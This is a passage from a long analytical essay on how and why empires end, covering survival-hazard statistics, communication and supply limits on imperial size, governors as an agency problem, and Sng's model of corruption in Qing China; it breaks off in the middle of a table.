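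CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, describes a stricter version of MOROS in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Another version includes only the 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres. CSER advises researchers to use all versions, because very large empires may survive at different rates from ordinary states. That difference could affect the main analysis, since most of its 324 states were not empires on the scale of Rome or Han China.

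Some very long-lived polities are missing too, including Elam, in what is now Iran, and Venice. They are among 30 that Kemp left out because experts disagreed about their dates or about whether they were states. Elam is the longest-lived empire in Arbesman's list, at 1,000 years. Ciliberti's database gives it about 2,000 years and Venice just over 1,000. Leaving out very durable states overstates the risk of ending for old states, and leaving out brief ones understates it for young states, so both omissions make the risk appear to rise more steeply with age.

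### Mixing fragile and robust states

Even with perfect dates, the hazard of a whole group can differ from the hazard of every state in it. Suppose there are 1,000 states, half fragile and half robust. In each century, 80 per cent of the surviving fragile states and 20 per cent of the surviving robust ones end. No state grows weaker or stronger with age.

| Century | Fragile states at start | Robust states at start | States that end | Pooled risk |
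|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Second | 100 | 400 | 160 | 32% |
| Third | 20 | 320 | 80 | 24% |
| Fourth | 4 | 256 | 54 | 21% |

The pooled risk falls by more than half because the fragile states die first, leaving mostly robust ones. Demographers call unmeasured differences like these frailty, and *Frailty or resilience?* warns that they distort the mortality pattern of any population that has them.

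Mixing robust and fragile states can also hide ageing. Suppose the two groups start out equal in number, and that over four centuries the risk rises from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 per cent for robust states and from 50 to 70, 90 and 100 per cent for fragile ones. The pooled risk is then 30, 38, 40 and 42 per cent. It rises and then nearly levels off, like the risk Scheffer and colleagues found, even though every state's risk keeps rising with age. The plateau after two centuries therefore doesn't prove that old states stop ageing.

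The same reasoning applies to Arbesman and Ciliberti. Empires surely differed in strength, and those differences alone would make the pooled hazard fall. If it stayed level, something must have offset their effect. This could have been ageing in the individual empires or the shortage of short-lived states in the records.

Real populations of states do contain such differences. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African polities, found that in some countries the failure rate was high for new and old regimes but low in between, while other countries followed quite different patterns. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years. A true upper limit would make the hazard climb sharply towards that age, but the pooled curve shows no such climb.

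### Can the curve reveal the cause?

A constant hazard is consistent with Red Queen competition between neighbours, but internal politics can also produce one. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate from 221 BC to 1911, with a half-life of ten years. Many of those reigns ended in illness or a palace plot. An empire could likewise have a constant hazard if each succession carried the same small risk of civil war.

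A rising hazard can also come from outside. A state's hazard is roughly the number of serious shocks it meets per century, multiplied by the chance that any one of them ends it. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the rise to the second factor. Their co-author Tim Kohler, an archaeologist at Washington State University, describes droughts and other disasters as triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. But the shocks may also become more frequent or more severe. As a state expands it meets stronger neighbours, and over two centuries those neighbours have time to copy its weapons and form alliances. An empire may therefore face a better-organised enemy even though its own institutions are as sound as ever. Researchers describe the same kind of obsolescence in old firms.

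A dataset of empires usually includes some that collapsed from within and some that their neighbours annexed. In the computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30 per cent of the states collapsed and the rest were annexed, so a single curve of their lifespans would combine two processes.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, go further and name a cause. They fitted one equation to the territory of fourteen empires, in which the yearly growth rate at time t is

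r(1 − e^(α(t − T)))

Here T is the year of greatest extent, r is the growth rate long before the peak, and α is the rate at which a burden on the empire builds up. Well before the peak, the burden is close to zero and the empire grows at the rate r. At the peak, the burden cancels growth, and afterwards the empire shrinks faster and faster. Roman and colleagues call the burden the chronophage, or time-eater, and identify it with the rising cost of administration and coordination. For Britain, the fitted α is about 7 per cent a year, so the burden doubles every ten years. They compare this rate with the growth of the Colonial Service overseas, from about 1,000 officials in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or roughly 5 to 7 per cent a year.

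Nothing in the equation is specific to administration, so a hostile alliance whose strength grew by 7 per cent a year would produce the same curve. Four of the fourteen cases are wartime empires, including Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France, both of which were destroyed by enemy coalitions. The equation fits these four as well as it fits the Mughals, which suggests that it describes the shape of a rise and fall without identifying the cause. For Germany, the proxy for the burden is the square root of national output, which could as easily indicate strength.

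Roman and colleagues also smoothed the data in ways that favour gradual decline, removing sudden losses as probable quirks of record-keeping. Removing them is reasonable for the Mongols, whose area in Taagepera's list halves in a single year because he dated their break-up late. It is harder to defend for Portugal, which lost 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822 because Brazil became independent. Ciliberti found that most shorter-lived empires stayed near their full size until the end, which conflicts with the slow retreat that Roman and colleagues treat as universal.

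### Larger empires, but no longer-lived

In *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter of their 2024 book, Taagepera and Nemčok compare duration with size across five millennia. The largest empires have tended to spend about 180 years above half their maximum size. Including lesser but still major states lowers the figure to 100 years. Ciliberti's mean of 298 years isn't comparable with either figure because it counts from an empire's foundation to its end.

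The largest empires became far larger over that period but did not last any longer. Discover's analysis of Arbesman's list also shows no increase in duration. The correlation between an empire's date and its duration was −0.23, so later empires lasted slightly less long, if anything, though date accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation.

Taagepera and Nemčok also find that empires that grew slowly tended to last longer. The median empire lasted 2.5 times as long as it took to rise, although individual cases vary hugely. Part of this link is automatic, because an empire that falls after fifty years cannot have spent a century growing. The rest may arise because slow conquerors have time to install officials and win over local elites before taking the next province.

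The flat trend in duration is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow communication brought empires down, because mounted couriers and later the telegraph should then have made empires last longer. Rulers may have used each improvement to expand until their empire was under as much strain as earlier ones. Or empires may have ended for reasons that faster messages did little to change, such as disputed successions and rivals who soon had couriers and telegraphs of their own.

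## How far could orders and armies reach?

To put down a revolt in a distant province, a ruler has to hear of it, decide what to do, and get troops there before the rebels have seized the treasury, raised an army and found allies. Engineers call a sequence like this a control loop. Information travels in, a correction travels out, and the correction works only if it arrives before the trouble has outgrown it. For a province d kilometres from the capital, the loop takes

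T = d/v + k + d/u

Here v is the courier's speed in kilometres a day, u is the army's speed, and k is the number of days the ruler spends deciding.

Taagepera estimated that a mounted messenger without relays could cover at most 100 kilometres a day. Armies were much slower. According to Seshat's *Largest Communication Distance*, a table of distances between capitals and their farthest provincial centres, the 1,070-kilometre march from Vienna to Bucharest took 42 days under the Habsburgs, or about 25 kilometres a day. At these speeds, if the ruler takes a week to decide, an army from the capital reaches a revolt 650 kilometres away about 40 days after the messenger sets out, and one 1,300 kilometres away after 72 days.

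Most of the 72 days are spent marching, so a relay post almost four times as fast as a single rider would cut the total only to about 62. Faster messages help far more when soldiers are already stationed in the province, because the capital then only has to receive a report and send back an order. At a distance of 1,300 kilometres, that takes 33 days with ordinary riders and two weeks with relays, including the week of deliberation. But the ruler must then trust the commander in the province, who may be the one rebelling.

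Provincial people could also withhold news, a problem that better roads or horses could not solve. *Bounding Empires and Political/Military Networks Using Archaeological Data*, by the archaeologist Michael Smith, lists concealing information that the imperial government wanted as one of the ways they dealt with distant empires.

### A week's ride from the capital

Taagepera converted area into distance by treating an empire as a circle with the capital at its centre. His maximum area for empires before 700 BC, 1.3 million square kilometres, gives a radius of about 650 kilometres. A messenger covering 100 kilometres a day would take about a week to travel that far, and Taagepera concluded that central control tended to fade beyond a week's distance.

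A circular empire of 5 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Persia, has a radius of about 1,300 kilometres. Doubling the radius quadruples the area. Taagepera credited relay stations with part of the increase in size, but thought that Persia's appointed governors had also allowed it to control places more days' travel away.

Whether Persia extended the limit in days depends on whether one measures to the average frontier or to the farthest province. A courier who changed horses at stations about 23 kilometres apart could ride the roughly 2,600 kilometres from Sardis, near the Aegean, to Susa in a week, or about 370 kilometres a day. At that speed, a message covered Taagepera's 1,300 kilometres to the average frontier in three and a half days, half the old limit. But the same post needed about 15 days to reach the remotest parts of the empire, twice the old limit.

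Egypt fits the circle even less well. The Old Kingdom covered about 0.4 million square kilometres. A circle of that area would have a radius of about 360 kilometres, but the distance along the Nile from Memphis to the fort at Buhen was 1,000 to 1,100 kilometres, according to Seshat. Seshat's estimates for the New Kingdom are that a message sent by boat from Memphis took three weeks to reach Thebes and up to three months to reach Napata, in what is now Sudan. A courier may have been faster by land, but is very unlikely to have reached Napata in a week.

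Not every kingdom had messengers who covered 100 kilometres a day. In East Francia, the eastern part of Charlemagne's divided empire, a rider took eight to ten days to cover the 350 to 400 kilometres from Regensburg to Saxony. At that pace, a rider could travel about 280 kilometres in a week, and a circle with that radius covers about a quarter of a million square kilometres.

### From half a day to two weeks

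Other researchers have proposed shorter and longer limits. The shortest is for chiefdoms, in which a leader of high birth rules without specialised officials. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bureaucracy is good* explains that a chief does best to avoid delegating authority. This limits the territory to about half a day's walk from the centre, or 15 to 19 miles, so the chief or anyone the chief sends can go out and return the same day.

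Spencer (2010), in *Territorial expansion and primary state formation*, tested a related idea on the six regions where states arose without an existing state to copy: Mesoamerica, Peru, Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and China. In each, the first signs of state institutions appeared at about the time that a centre first took control of places more than a day's round trip away. *On State Formation and Territorial Expansion* (2012) disputes Spencer's causal claim. Because the two changes appear together in the archaeological record, it can't show which caused the other, but the timing suggests that centres came to rule places beyond that distance by delegating power to officials rather than by travelling faster.

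The longest proposed limit is 14 days' travel from the capital by the fastest transport available. In *Quantitative dynamics of human empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel (2012) studied twenty empires over almost 3,000 years and argued that the empires stopped growing at that distance. In the Inca empire, one of their examples, runners could reach Cuzco from the last frontier in 14 days over a network of 40,000 kilometres of unpaved roads.

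The area that each limit allows depends heavily on the speed of travel:

| Limit | Distance from centre | Area of a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day on foot | 24–31 km | 1,800–3,000 km² |
| About a week at 100 km a day | 650 km | 1.3 million km² |
| Two weeks at 100 km a day | 1,400 km | 6.2 million km² |
| Two weeks at 370 km a day | 5,200 km | 85 million km² |

If Persia could have extended two weeks' travel from its capital by the fastest transport, it could have covered an area equal to almost two-thirds of the world's dry land outside Antarctica, but it held only 4 per cent. The two-week limit fits much better at an ordinary rider's speed of 100 kilometres a day. A circle with a radius of two weeks' ride then covers 6.2 million square kilometres, close to the size at which Persia and several Chinese dynasties stopped growing. Perhaps the speed of people mattered more than the speed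 of letters. Persian kings sent inspectors to report on conditions in the provinces, and an inspector with baggage and an escort could not travel as fast as the post. But a researcher who chooses the type of traveller after seeing the empires' areas can make many different limits fit.

The distances in Seshat give the rule mixed support. At a travel speed of 100 kilometres a day, the farthest provincial capital was 11 days from the imperial capital in Qin China and 45 days in Alexander's Macedonian empire, which broke up soon after he died. Seshat's figures should be used with care. The entry for Plantagenet England records 650 miles as 650 kilometres, and the entry for the Golden Horde, which held 5.5 million square kilometres in 1350, gives a maximum distance of only 300 kilometres. The data on message times are worse. Most records have no figure, and one gives the time by horse relay from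 St Petersburg to Vladivostok before 1853, when Vladivostok did not yet exist.

Marchetti and Ausubel also concede that some empires, "especially the very large ones", exceeded the two-week limit. Britain and Spain governed distant lands through viceroys, which they call a weak and dangerous solution. Because the exceptions include some of the largest empires, the two-week limit is a poor rule for the maximum size of an empire.

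### What a relay post cost

A relay post was expensive because horses and riders had to wait at every stop whether or not a message came. In *The Geography of State Communication*, Koh and Tunçer reconstructed the Ottoman relay post from fiscal registers of 1756 to 1767. At its greatest extent, the system had more than 200 official stations and linked Belgrade to Baghdad, 3,127 kilometres apart. It carried only government business. Towns and villages near the stations supplied horses and money as part of their taxes.

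In 1698 the grand vizier set the yearly cost of a post horse at 147.5 guruş, or 50 akçe a day (120 akçe made one guruş). This included equipment and the wages of grooms and cooks. An unskilled labourer in Istanbul had earned about 27 akçe a day a few years earlier, so keeping one horse ready cost nearly twice a labourer's wage. Üsküdar, the first station on the Asian side of Istanbul, had a budget of 240,000 akçe for 1689–90, and the treasury paid more than a third of it.

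The vizier expected courier fees to cover about half the cost of each horse. He assumed that a horse made 90 trips a year, and his formula implied ten-hour trips at 10 akçe an hour. The horse would therefore earn 9,000 akçe, or 75 guruş, and local taxes were to supply the other 72.5. But where the next station was only six hours away, a horse making the same number of trips earned 45 guruş and cost just as much to keep.

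Busy stations tended to have short stages, so the stations the post relied on most were often underfunded. Akşehir had an official quota of 9 horses but enough traffic for 18. At Karacaviran, recorded revenue covered less than half the running costs, while quiet Nevşehir took in more than six times what it needed. Koh and Tunçer caution that the registers leave out cash payments, which may have eased some deficits.

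The Ottoman government had the information to correct this, but took generations to act on it or never did. Postmasters sent in detailed records of who had taken horses and where they were going, and clerks in Istanbul compiled them into registers for decades. Yet the figures of 1698 remained in the accounts until late in the eighteenth century. A petition could sometimes get a quota changed. In 1670 the people of Eskişehir, who officially owed 4 horses but had to keep 30 or 40, won a new quota of 10. Officials checked the claim against old documents and apparently did not send anyone to count.

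Relay posts also changed little over time. Koh and Tunçer cite a remark by Thomas Allsen, a historian of the Mongols, that information moved at about the same speed in the 1840s as in 840 BC. If he is right, fast couriers existed three centuries before the Persian empire, when Assyria, the largest state in western Asia, covered less than half a million square kilometres. Faster couriers then wouldn't explain much of the growth between Assyria and the Russia of 1800, which was nearly forty times as large, though the spread of relay posts over longer routes may explain some of it.

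### Strength lost with distance

Armies weaken as they move away from home. They leave garrisons behind, lose men to disease and desertion, and need more of their strength to guard supplies. The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), called the rate of this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. In its simplest form,

S(d) = H − cd

S is the strength a state can apply at distance d, H is its strength at home, and c is the strength lost with each kilometre.

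Suppose an empire has a home strength of 100 and loses 0.05 per kilometre. Its strength runs out at 2,000 kilometres. If rebels in any province can muster a strength of 20, the empire can defeat them out to 1,600 kilometres, where its own strength has fallen to 20. That is an internal limit. Now put a rival with a home strength of 60 in a capital 1,000 kilometres away, with the same gradient. The two armies are equally strong where

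100 − 0.05d = 60 − 0.05(1,000 − d)

which gives d = 900. In that direction the rival stops the empire 700 kilometres before revolts would have done. With the rival gone, the empire could grow until the internal limit took over.

If better roads lower the gradient to 0.04 for both sides, the point of equal strength moves to 1,000 kilometres, the rival's own capital. Better transport therefore helps the stronger state even when its enemy has the same roads. If both lose strength faster, at 0.1 per kilometre, that point moves back to 700 kilometres and the weaker state is safer. Archaeologists have used a similar model to estimate ancient borders. In one by Renfrew and Level, described by Smith, each centre's influence falls with distance, and the steepness of the fall determines whether the landscape holds a few large polities or many small ones.

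In practice, an army's strength declines unevenly with distance. It declines faster across deserts and mountains than along a navigable river. A garrison or stocked depot acts as a new base from which strength starts to decline again, and Boulding recognised that forward positions reduce the loss.

### Armies and their food

Supply accounts for part of the gradient. Donald Engels worked through the arithmetic in *Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army* (1978). In round numbers close to his, a soldier eats 3 pounds of grain a day, and a pack animal carries 250 pounds but eats 10 pounds of grain a day itself. Where it finds no grass, it needs another 10 pounds of fodder. For N soldiers and A animals to carry enough food for d days,

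250A = d(3N + 10A)

The left side is what the animals carry, and the right side is what men and animals eat. Solving for the number of animals gives

A = 3dN / (250 − 10d)

As d approaches 25 days, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the number of animals becomes infinite, because each animal eats its whole load and delivers nothing. Without grazing, 20 replaces 10 and the limit falls to 12.5 days. An army of 10,000 would need:

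| Days of food | Animals, with grazing | Animals, without grazing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 2,800 | 36,000 |
| 20 | 12,000 | Impossible |
| 24 | 72,000 | Impossible |

An army that marches 25 kilometres a day and lives only on what it brings can go at most 625 kilometres, one way. That is close to the 650 kilometres Taagepera explained by the speed of messages, so the reach of armies could explain the size of the early empires just as well. The match may be a coincidence, since few armies lived only on their baggage. Soldiers carried some food themselves, and most armies took or bought grain on the way. Engels stressed how much Alexander relied on supplies arranged in advance with officials who had surrendered. The limit matters most in deserts, in country the enemy has stripped of food, and before the harvest.

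Ships could carry food much farther than pack trains because their crews ate little of it. Suppose a ship carries 100 tonnes of grain and a crew of 20 who eat as much as soldiers do. The crew eats about 27 kilograms a day, which is less than 1 per cent of the cargo over 25 days. A pack train would eat its entire load in that time. One such cargo feeds 10,000 men for a week. Empires with coasts or navigable rivers, such as Rome on the Mediterranean and Egypt on the Nile, could therefore send armies much farther by water than by road, although storms and the seasons could hold a fleet in port.

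If an army's animals live entirely on grass, the 10d in the formula disappears, and the number of animals rises only in proportion to the length of the march. This probably helps explain why the Mongols could campaign so far across the steppe. Grazing would have helped them less in farmland and forest.

### Empires that waited months for an answer

In 1825 a ship with steam engines as well as sails took 113 days from Falmouth to Calcutta, the capital of British India, according to Seshat. At that speed, sending a question and getting an answer would take more than seven months, even if the reply left immediately. Wellington in New Zealand was farther, 20,776 kilometres from Plymouth by sea. Yet by 1850 the British Empire was the largest in the world, at 23 million square kilometres.

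Spain is a harder case for the view that delay limits size, because its empire was also durable. Letters between Madrid and the viceroy in Lima took months each way, yet Spain ruled most of its American mainland for about three centuries. Its territory more than doubled, from 5.2 million square kilometres in 1600 to 13.5 million in 1800, without any great improvement in the speed of its orders. Taagepera himself thought that long-distance messages became little faster until the telegraph.

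The Mongols had horse relays, but their realm stretched roughly 5,000 kilometres from Mongolia to the steppe north of the Black Sea. A single rider covering 100 kilometres a day would have needed seven weeks to cross it. A relay as fast as Persia's would have needed two, so the Mongol post could in principle have carried a report and its answer within a month. Moving an army that far would have taken months. The western and Central Asian parts were autonomous from 1260, which is consistent with the view that delay weakens central control. But the Mongol princes also had quarrels that faster letters would not have settled.

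Britain and Spain held distant colonies by handling most of the response to a revolt locally. A viceroy heard of the revolt, decided what to do, and sent local troops paid from local taxes. The king learned of it afterwards. Much of the opposition was also weaker than a European state, as Taagepera argued about overseas conquest in general. A governor facing a strong neighbour might have needed help from home long before it could arrive.

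### Why should there be a characteristic time?

Marchetti and Ausubel offer a biological explanation for their two-week limit. They argue that people must renew their submission to a chief at least once every lunar cycle of 28 days, which leaves 14 days to travel each way. They trace this to early communities in which, they claim, women's fertility followed the moon's cycle and men re-established their ranking every month. They also cite the monthly meetings of company managers as evidence. They call the argument a "daring anthropological leap". It is too speculative to support a law of history, and it does not fit Spain's empire, whose American subjects did not renew their submission in Madrid every month.

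The control loop, the time a ruler needs to receive a report and return an answer, is a better reason to expect some limit, but the limit varies with the problem. The answer has to arrive before the problem becomes irreversible. A mutiny may spread within days, a rebel governor may need a season to raise an army, and a bad tax assessment can wait until next year. If messages travel 100 kilometres a day, a ruler who must receive a report and return an answer within 30 days can deal with places up to 1,500 kilometres away. If a year is soon enough, the distance is about 18,000 kilometres. London could choose who governed India, but it was too far away to decide how to meet an attack there the following week.

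Each task of government therefore has its own maximum distance. As an empire grows, the capital first loses the ability to direct local battles, then the ability to settle urgent disputes. It keeps the power to appoint governors and collect tribute the longest. The proposed limits, from half a day for chiefs to two weeks for emperors, may simply reflect which of these tasks a ruler insisted on doing in person.

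Long delays thus limit how much the capital can decide before they limit how much land the empire can hold. They affect size indirectly, because a distant official needs armies and powers to act alone, and these would also let him break away. But distance does not fully determine how closely an empire controls its provinces. Smith contrasts the Inka empire, which ruled its provinces directly and built in a standard imperial style across them, with the Aztec empire, which conquered city-states but left their administration largely to local rulers and founded no cities there. The Aztec empire was far smaller, so greater distances can't explain its reliance on local rulers.

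This difference also affects what the measured areas mean. Taagepera counted tributary territory in full, so his lists include some land where rulers in the capital decided little beyond the amount of tribute.

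## Why would growth weaken a state from inside?

A viceroy with his own army and treasury can put down a revolt without waiting for orders, but nobody in the capital can see what else he does with them. Economists call this an agency problem. The ruler relies on a distant official who has his own interests and whose actions the ruler cannot observe. If the problem gets worse as the territory grows, it sets an internal limit on size. Overextension would set another, because beyond some distance land costs more to hold than it yields.

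### Ibn Khaldun and Montesquieu on size

Ibn Khaldun wrote that "each dynasty has a certain amount of provinces and lands, and no more" (*Excerpt from the Muqaddimah*). He finished the *Muqaddimah*, his introduction to world history, in 1377, after spending much of his career advising rulers in North Africa.

His argument starts from manpower. A founding group wins power through *asabiyah*, the solidarity that makes its members fight for one another. It must then post those members across the provinces as guards and tax collectors. Once all of them have posts, the realm has reached its full extent, and the dynasty cannot defend anything more it conquers. If the group has 100,000 men and a province needs 5,000, the dynasty can hold 20 provinces, regardless of how fast its messages travel.

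An empire could escape this limit by recruiting the people it conquers. Rome did so for centuries, and in AD 212 it gave citizenship to almost all its free inhabitants. Ibn Khaldun doubted that recruits would be as loyal. In his account, the ruler comes to fear his own relatives, kills or humiliates them, and replaces them with clients and hired soldiers unrelated to him. The frontier garrisons thin out. Rebels, some from the ruling family, go to remote regions where his troops can't catch them, and the realm shrinks from its edges or splits into two or three. Meanwhile, luxury at court raises spending, so the ruler imposes new taxes and then confiscates property.

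Ibn Khaldun allowed one exception to his theory. He wrote that after generations of obedience, subjects may no longer be able to imagine disobeying, and the dynasty can survive on hired soldiers long after its solidarity has gone. This exception makes the theory hard to test, because a dynasty that falls early and one that lasts for centuries would both fit.

Four centuries later, Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), argued that the right size for a state depends on its form of government. A republic must be small, because in a large one the public good gives way to "a thousand private views". A monarchy should be of moderate size. If it is very large, nobles on distant estates may stop obeying the monarch, since they have little to fear from "too slow and too distant a government". A large empire therefore needs a despot, whose quick decisions make up for the distance and whose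 governors obey out of fear.

Fear is an unreliable way to control governors. It deters a governor only if the ruler is likely to find out what he has done, which is less likely in a distant province. A governor who expects to be executed on a rumour also has a strong reason to rebel first.

Montesquieu recommended a different remedy, a confederate republic, in which small states govern themselves and join together for defence. He reasoned that a small republic falls to a foreign army and a large one to an "internal imperfection". *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, a LessWrong post, supports a similar idea with a fable in which the subjects of neighbouring kingdoms flock to join a wise king. Each newcomer strengthens the realm against foreign enemies but does not protect it from plotters at court, and a single noble uses a poisoned sandwich to gain the whole enlarged realm.

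One commenter on the post argues that the cost of defending a territory grows with the length of its border, while the cost of guarding against internal threats grows with its area. If a circular empire doubles its radius, its border doubles and its area quadruples. It then spends half as much per province on frontier defence, but no less per province on watching its own officials. A federation divides the work of watching officials among its members, and a plotter who seizes the centre doesn't automatically gain the rest. But members may withhold taxes or troops when the centre needs them.

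### The governor's dilemma

A general with enough troops to defend a frontier also has enough to march on the capital. In AD 69 Rome's Rhine legions made their commander Vitellius emperor, and before the end of the year the armies of the East and the Danube had replaced him with Vespasian. In 193 Septimius Severus took Rome with the Danube legions. As a precaution, he then split Syria, whose governor had commanded three legions, into two provinces. Such precautions did not work for long, and between 235 and 284 Roman armies proclaimed more than twenty emperors.

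By 755, the general An Lushan held three frontier commands in the north-east of Tang China, with well over 100,000 troops. He rebelled that winter and captured the eastern capital, Luoyang, in about a month and the main capital, Chang'an, the following summer. The war lasted until 763. The dynasty survived until 907, partly by leaving several north-eastern provinces to military governors who passed their posts to their sons and sent little or no tax to the court.

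The loss-of-strength gradient shows how much force a ruler can safely delegate to a distant governor. Suppose again that the capital's army has a strength of 100 at home and loses 0.05 for each kilometre it travels. A governor at distance d can defeat that army if his own force exceeds 100 − 0.05d.

| Force the frontier needs | Distance at which the governor can match the capital |
|---|---|
| 20 (policing only) | 1,600 km |
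| 40 (raiders across the border) | 1,200 km |
| 60 (a strong neighbouring state) | 800 km |

The governor's dilemma is therefore only partly an internal limit. A stronger enemy forces the ruler to arm his governors more heavily, which shortens the distance at which he can trust them. An empire that had defeated all its rivals could cut its frontier armies to the size needed for policing, which would extend that distance from 800 to 1,600 kilometres.

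Rulers found several ways to make rebellion harder, but each had a drawback. If one official commands the troops and another controls the money, neither can easily revolt, but they may also fail to act together against an invasion. A governor who moves every few years gains no local following, but he learns little about the province and has reason to enrich himself quickly. Troops held in reserve near the ruler can defeat a rebel governor, but they can also depose the ruler, as Rome's Praetorian Guard did more than once.

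After 960, the emperors of Song China put civilians in charge of generals and kept their best troops near the capital. No general overthrew the dynasty, but in 1127 the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, conquered the northern half of its territory. Many historians blame the army's weakness partly on those controls.

### Light taxes and heavy burdens in Qing China

Officials can also weaken a state without rebelling, by stealing from its taxpayers. The best-developed economic model of this problem is in Sng's *Size and dynastic decline* (2014), which argues that China's size was one reason for its relative decline in the nineteenth century. Sng sets out the model and the evidence in detail in a 2011 draft.

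The ruler sets a tax rate, τ, and sends officials to collect it. Each official adds an illegal surcharge, ε, and keeps it. He takes nothing extra from the local elite, who could complain to the court, so the peasants pay all of it. The ruler sometimes detects the theft, and the chance that he does rises faster and faster as the surcharge grows. An official therefore chooses ε to maximise

εY − q(ε)U

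Here Y is the peasants' income, q(ε) is the chance of detection and U is the punishment. If the peasants pay more than a fraction r of their income, they revolt. An absolute ruler wants as much revenue as he can safely take, so he sets

τ = r − ε

The peasants pay r whether monitoring is good or poor. When it is poor, more of r goes to the officials and less to the state, so peasants can bear a heavy burden even when the official tax is light.

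A simplified version shows why prosperity can make matters worse. If the chance of detection rises with the square of the surcharge, the official's best surcharge is Y/m, where m combines the quality of monitoring with the severity of punishment. Let the peasants' limit be 30 per cent, and ignore the elite and the cost of administration.

| Peasants' income | Good monitoring (m = 1,000): tax rate | Revenue | Poor monitoring (m = 500): tax rate | Revenue |
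|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 12.5 | 20% | 10 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 10% | 10 |
| 150 | 15% | 22.5 | 0% | 0 |

When income triples, the well-informed ruler gains revenue, but the poorly informed one loses all of it. A richer province is more tempting to rob, so the ruler must cut the tax rate to leave room for the extra theft. In Sng's full model, a state goes bankrupt and collapses if its revenue falls to zero before its population stops growing.

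Harsher punishments and higher pay are limited remedies for corruption. The court's information is unreliable, so a severe crackdown also punishes honest officials and drives them out of the service. Raising pay enough to prevent extortion is expensive. In Sng's example, an official can extort $1,000 with a one-in-five risk of detection, and the ruler would have to offer him a wage above $4,000 to keep him honest.

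Sng tests the argument on the prefectures (groups of counties) of 1820. After he allowed for population density, both land tax per head and the number of counties per square kilometre fell with distance from Beijing. County density had little or no relation to distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, two earlier capitals, which suggests that the Qing had not simply inherited the pattern. He also notes that the three states that divided China in the sixth century had about 2,300 counties between them, while the Sui dynasty had 1,255 soon after it reunited the country.

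The state also grew weaker over time. Sng estimates that its tax revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 per cent of the population in 1685, 5.4 per cent in 1753 and 2.3 per cent in 1848. Most of that fall reflects population growth, since the population nearly tripled between 1650 and 1850 while revenue stagnated and then declined. The number of counties hardly changed, so the number of people under the average magistrate rose from just over 100,000 in 1700 to nearly 300,000 in 1850. By one estimate Sng cites, magistrates in the early nineteenth century collected about 45 million taels of silver a year in illegal income, more than the roughly 40 million that reached the treasury in the 1840s. He concedes that such estimates may be inaccurate.

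The order of events supports an internal cause for Qing weakness. Real revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and popular uprisings became more frequent from the 1770s, well before Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. But the Qing kept nearly all their territory through a century of fiscal decline. Poor control of officials left them too weak to respond well to later shocks, but it did not obviously limit how much land they could hold. *State capacity and great divergence, the case of Qing China (1644-1911)* (2014) even links the empire's large size and low taxes to dynastic stability.

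### Could the Qing have taxed more?

The main objection to Sng's explanation is that the Qing could have raised farm taxes but chose not to. Taisu Zhang (2023), in *The Uses and Limitations of Rationalist Explanations*, finds that agency problems, administrative capacity and similar factors can largely explain the taxes on trade, which rose when the state needed money. But these factors can't fully explain why farm taxes stayed flat from the early eighteenth century to the end of the nineteenth.

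Meng Zhang (2025) summarises the alternative in the review *Taisu Zhang, The Ideological Foundations of Qing Taxation*. Early Qing thinkers concluded that overtaxing a fragile countryside had destroyed the previous dynasty, the Ming. Officials came to believe that any further increase in farm taxes would cause revolt. They then stopped making systematic land surveys, which might have shown that there was more land and output to tax. The reviewer finds the argument convincing overall but thinks it may overstate how rigid the policy was, since farm taxes were significantly adjusted after the rebellions of the 1850s.

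Much of the disagreement is about why the surveys stopped. Sng reports that when the early Qing tried surveys on a small scale, local officials used them to extort fees. When the Yongzheng emperor (1723–35) made officials compete to report newly cleared land, they invented fields and taxed people on them. The belief that new taxes would ruin the peasants may therefore have been a reasonable response to dishonest officials. A belief shared across the whole government also wouldn't explain why taxes were lower farther from Beijing. But the Ming governed the same core provinces and raised the land tax three times in less than thirty years, so size did not force every dynasty to keep taxes low. A peasant uprising then overthrew the Ming, and both sides can cite this as support.

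Ma and Rubin's explanation depends less on distance. An absolute ruler can't credibly promise not to seize his officials' wealth. He may do best to pay them little, tax lightly, and let them keep whatever extra they collect out of his sight. He reassures them that he won't take this money by choosing not to build an administration that could find it. This would apply to a small absolutist state as well as to China, so light taxation alone is weak evidence that size was the cause.

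The Qing recovery after 1850 is evidence that the structure of government mattered. During the Taiping Rebellion (1850–64), which nearly toppled the dynasty, the court gave provincial governors more authority. Each province sent Beijing a fixed sum and kept the rest. Governors therefore had a reason to stop their subordinates from stealing the surplus, and each had a much smaller area to watch than the court did. Provincial forces defeated the rebels, and governors then reduced the burden on peasants without lowering the state's income. Giving governors more authority reduced corruption, but the court had to accept the risk that they would become too strong, and it never fully recovered the powers it had given away.

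### When land costs more than it pays

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a state expands until the cost of further expansion equals or exceeds the benefit. After that, he thought, the cost of holding its position tends to grow faster than its ability to pay, which weakens it against its rivals.

A simple illustration shows how an empire can pass the best stopping point without noticing. Suppose a circular empire collects revenue r from each square kilometre, and holding a square kilometre costs k times its distance from the capital. The outermost land covers its own cost until the radius reaches r/k, so the surplus is greatest there. The total surplus at radius R is

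πrR² − (2/3)πkR³

It falls to zero at 1.5 times the best radius, or 2.25 times the best area. If r is 100 coins and k is 0.1 coins per kilometre, the accounts look like this:

| Radius (km) | Area (million km²) | Revenue (million coins) | Holding cost (million coins) | Surplus (million coins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.1 | 113 | 45 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 314 | 209 | 105 |
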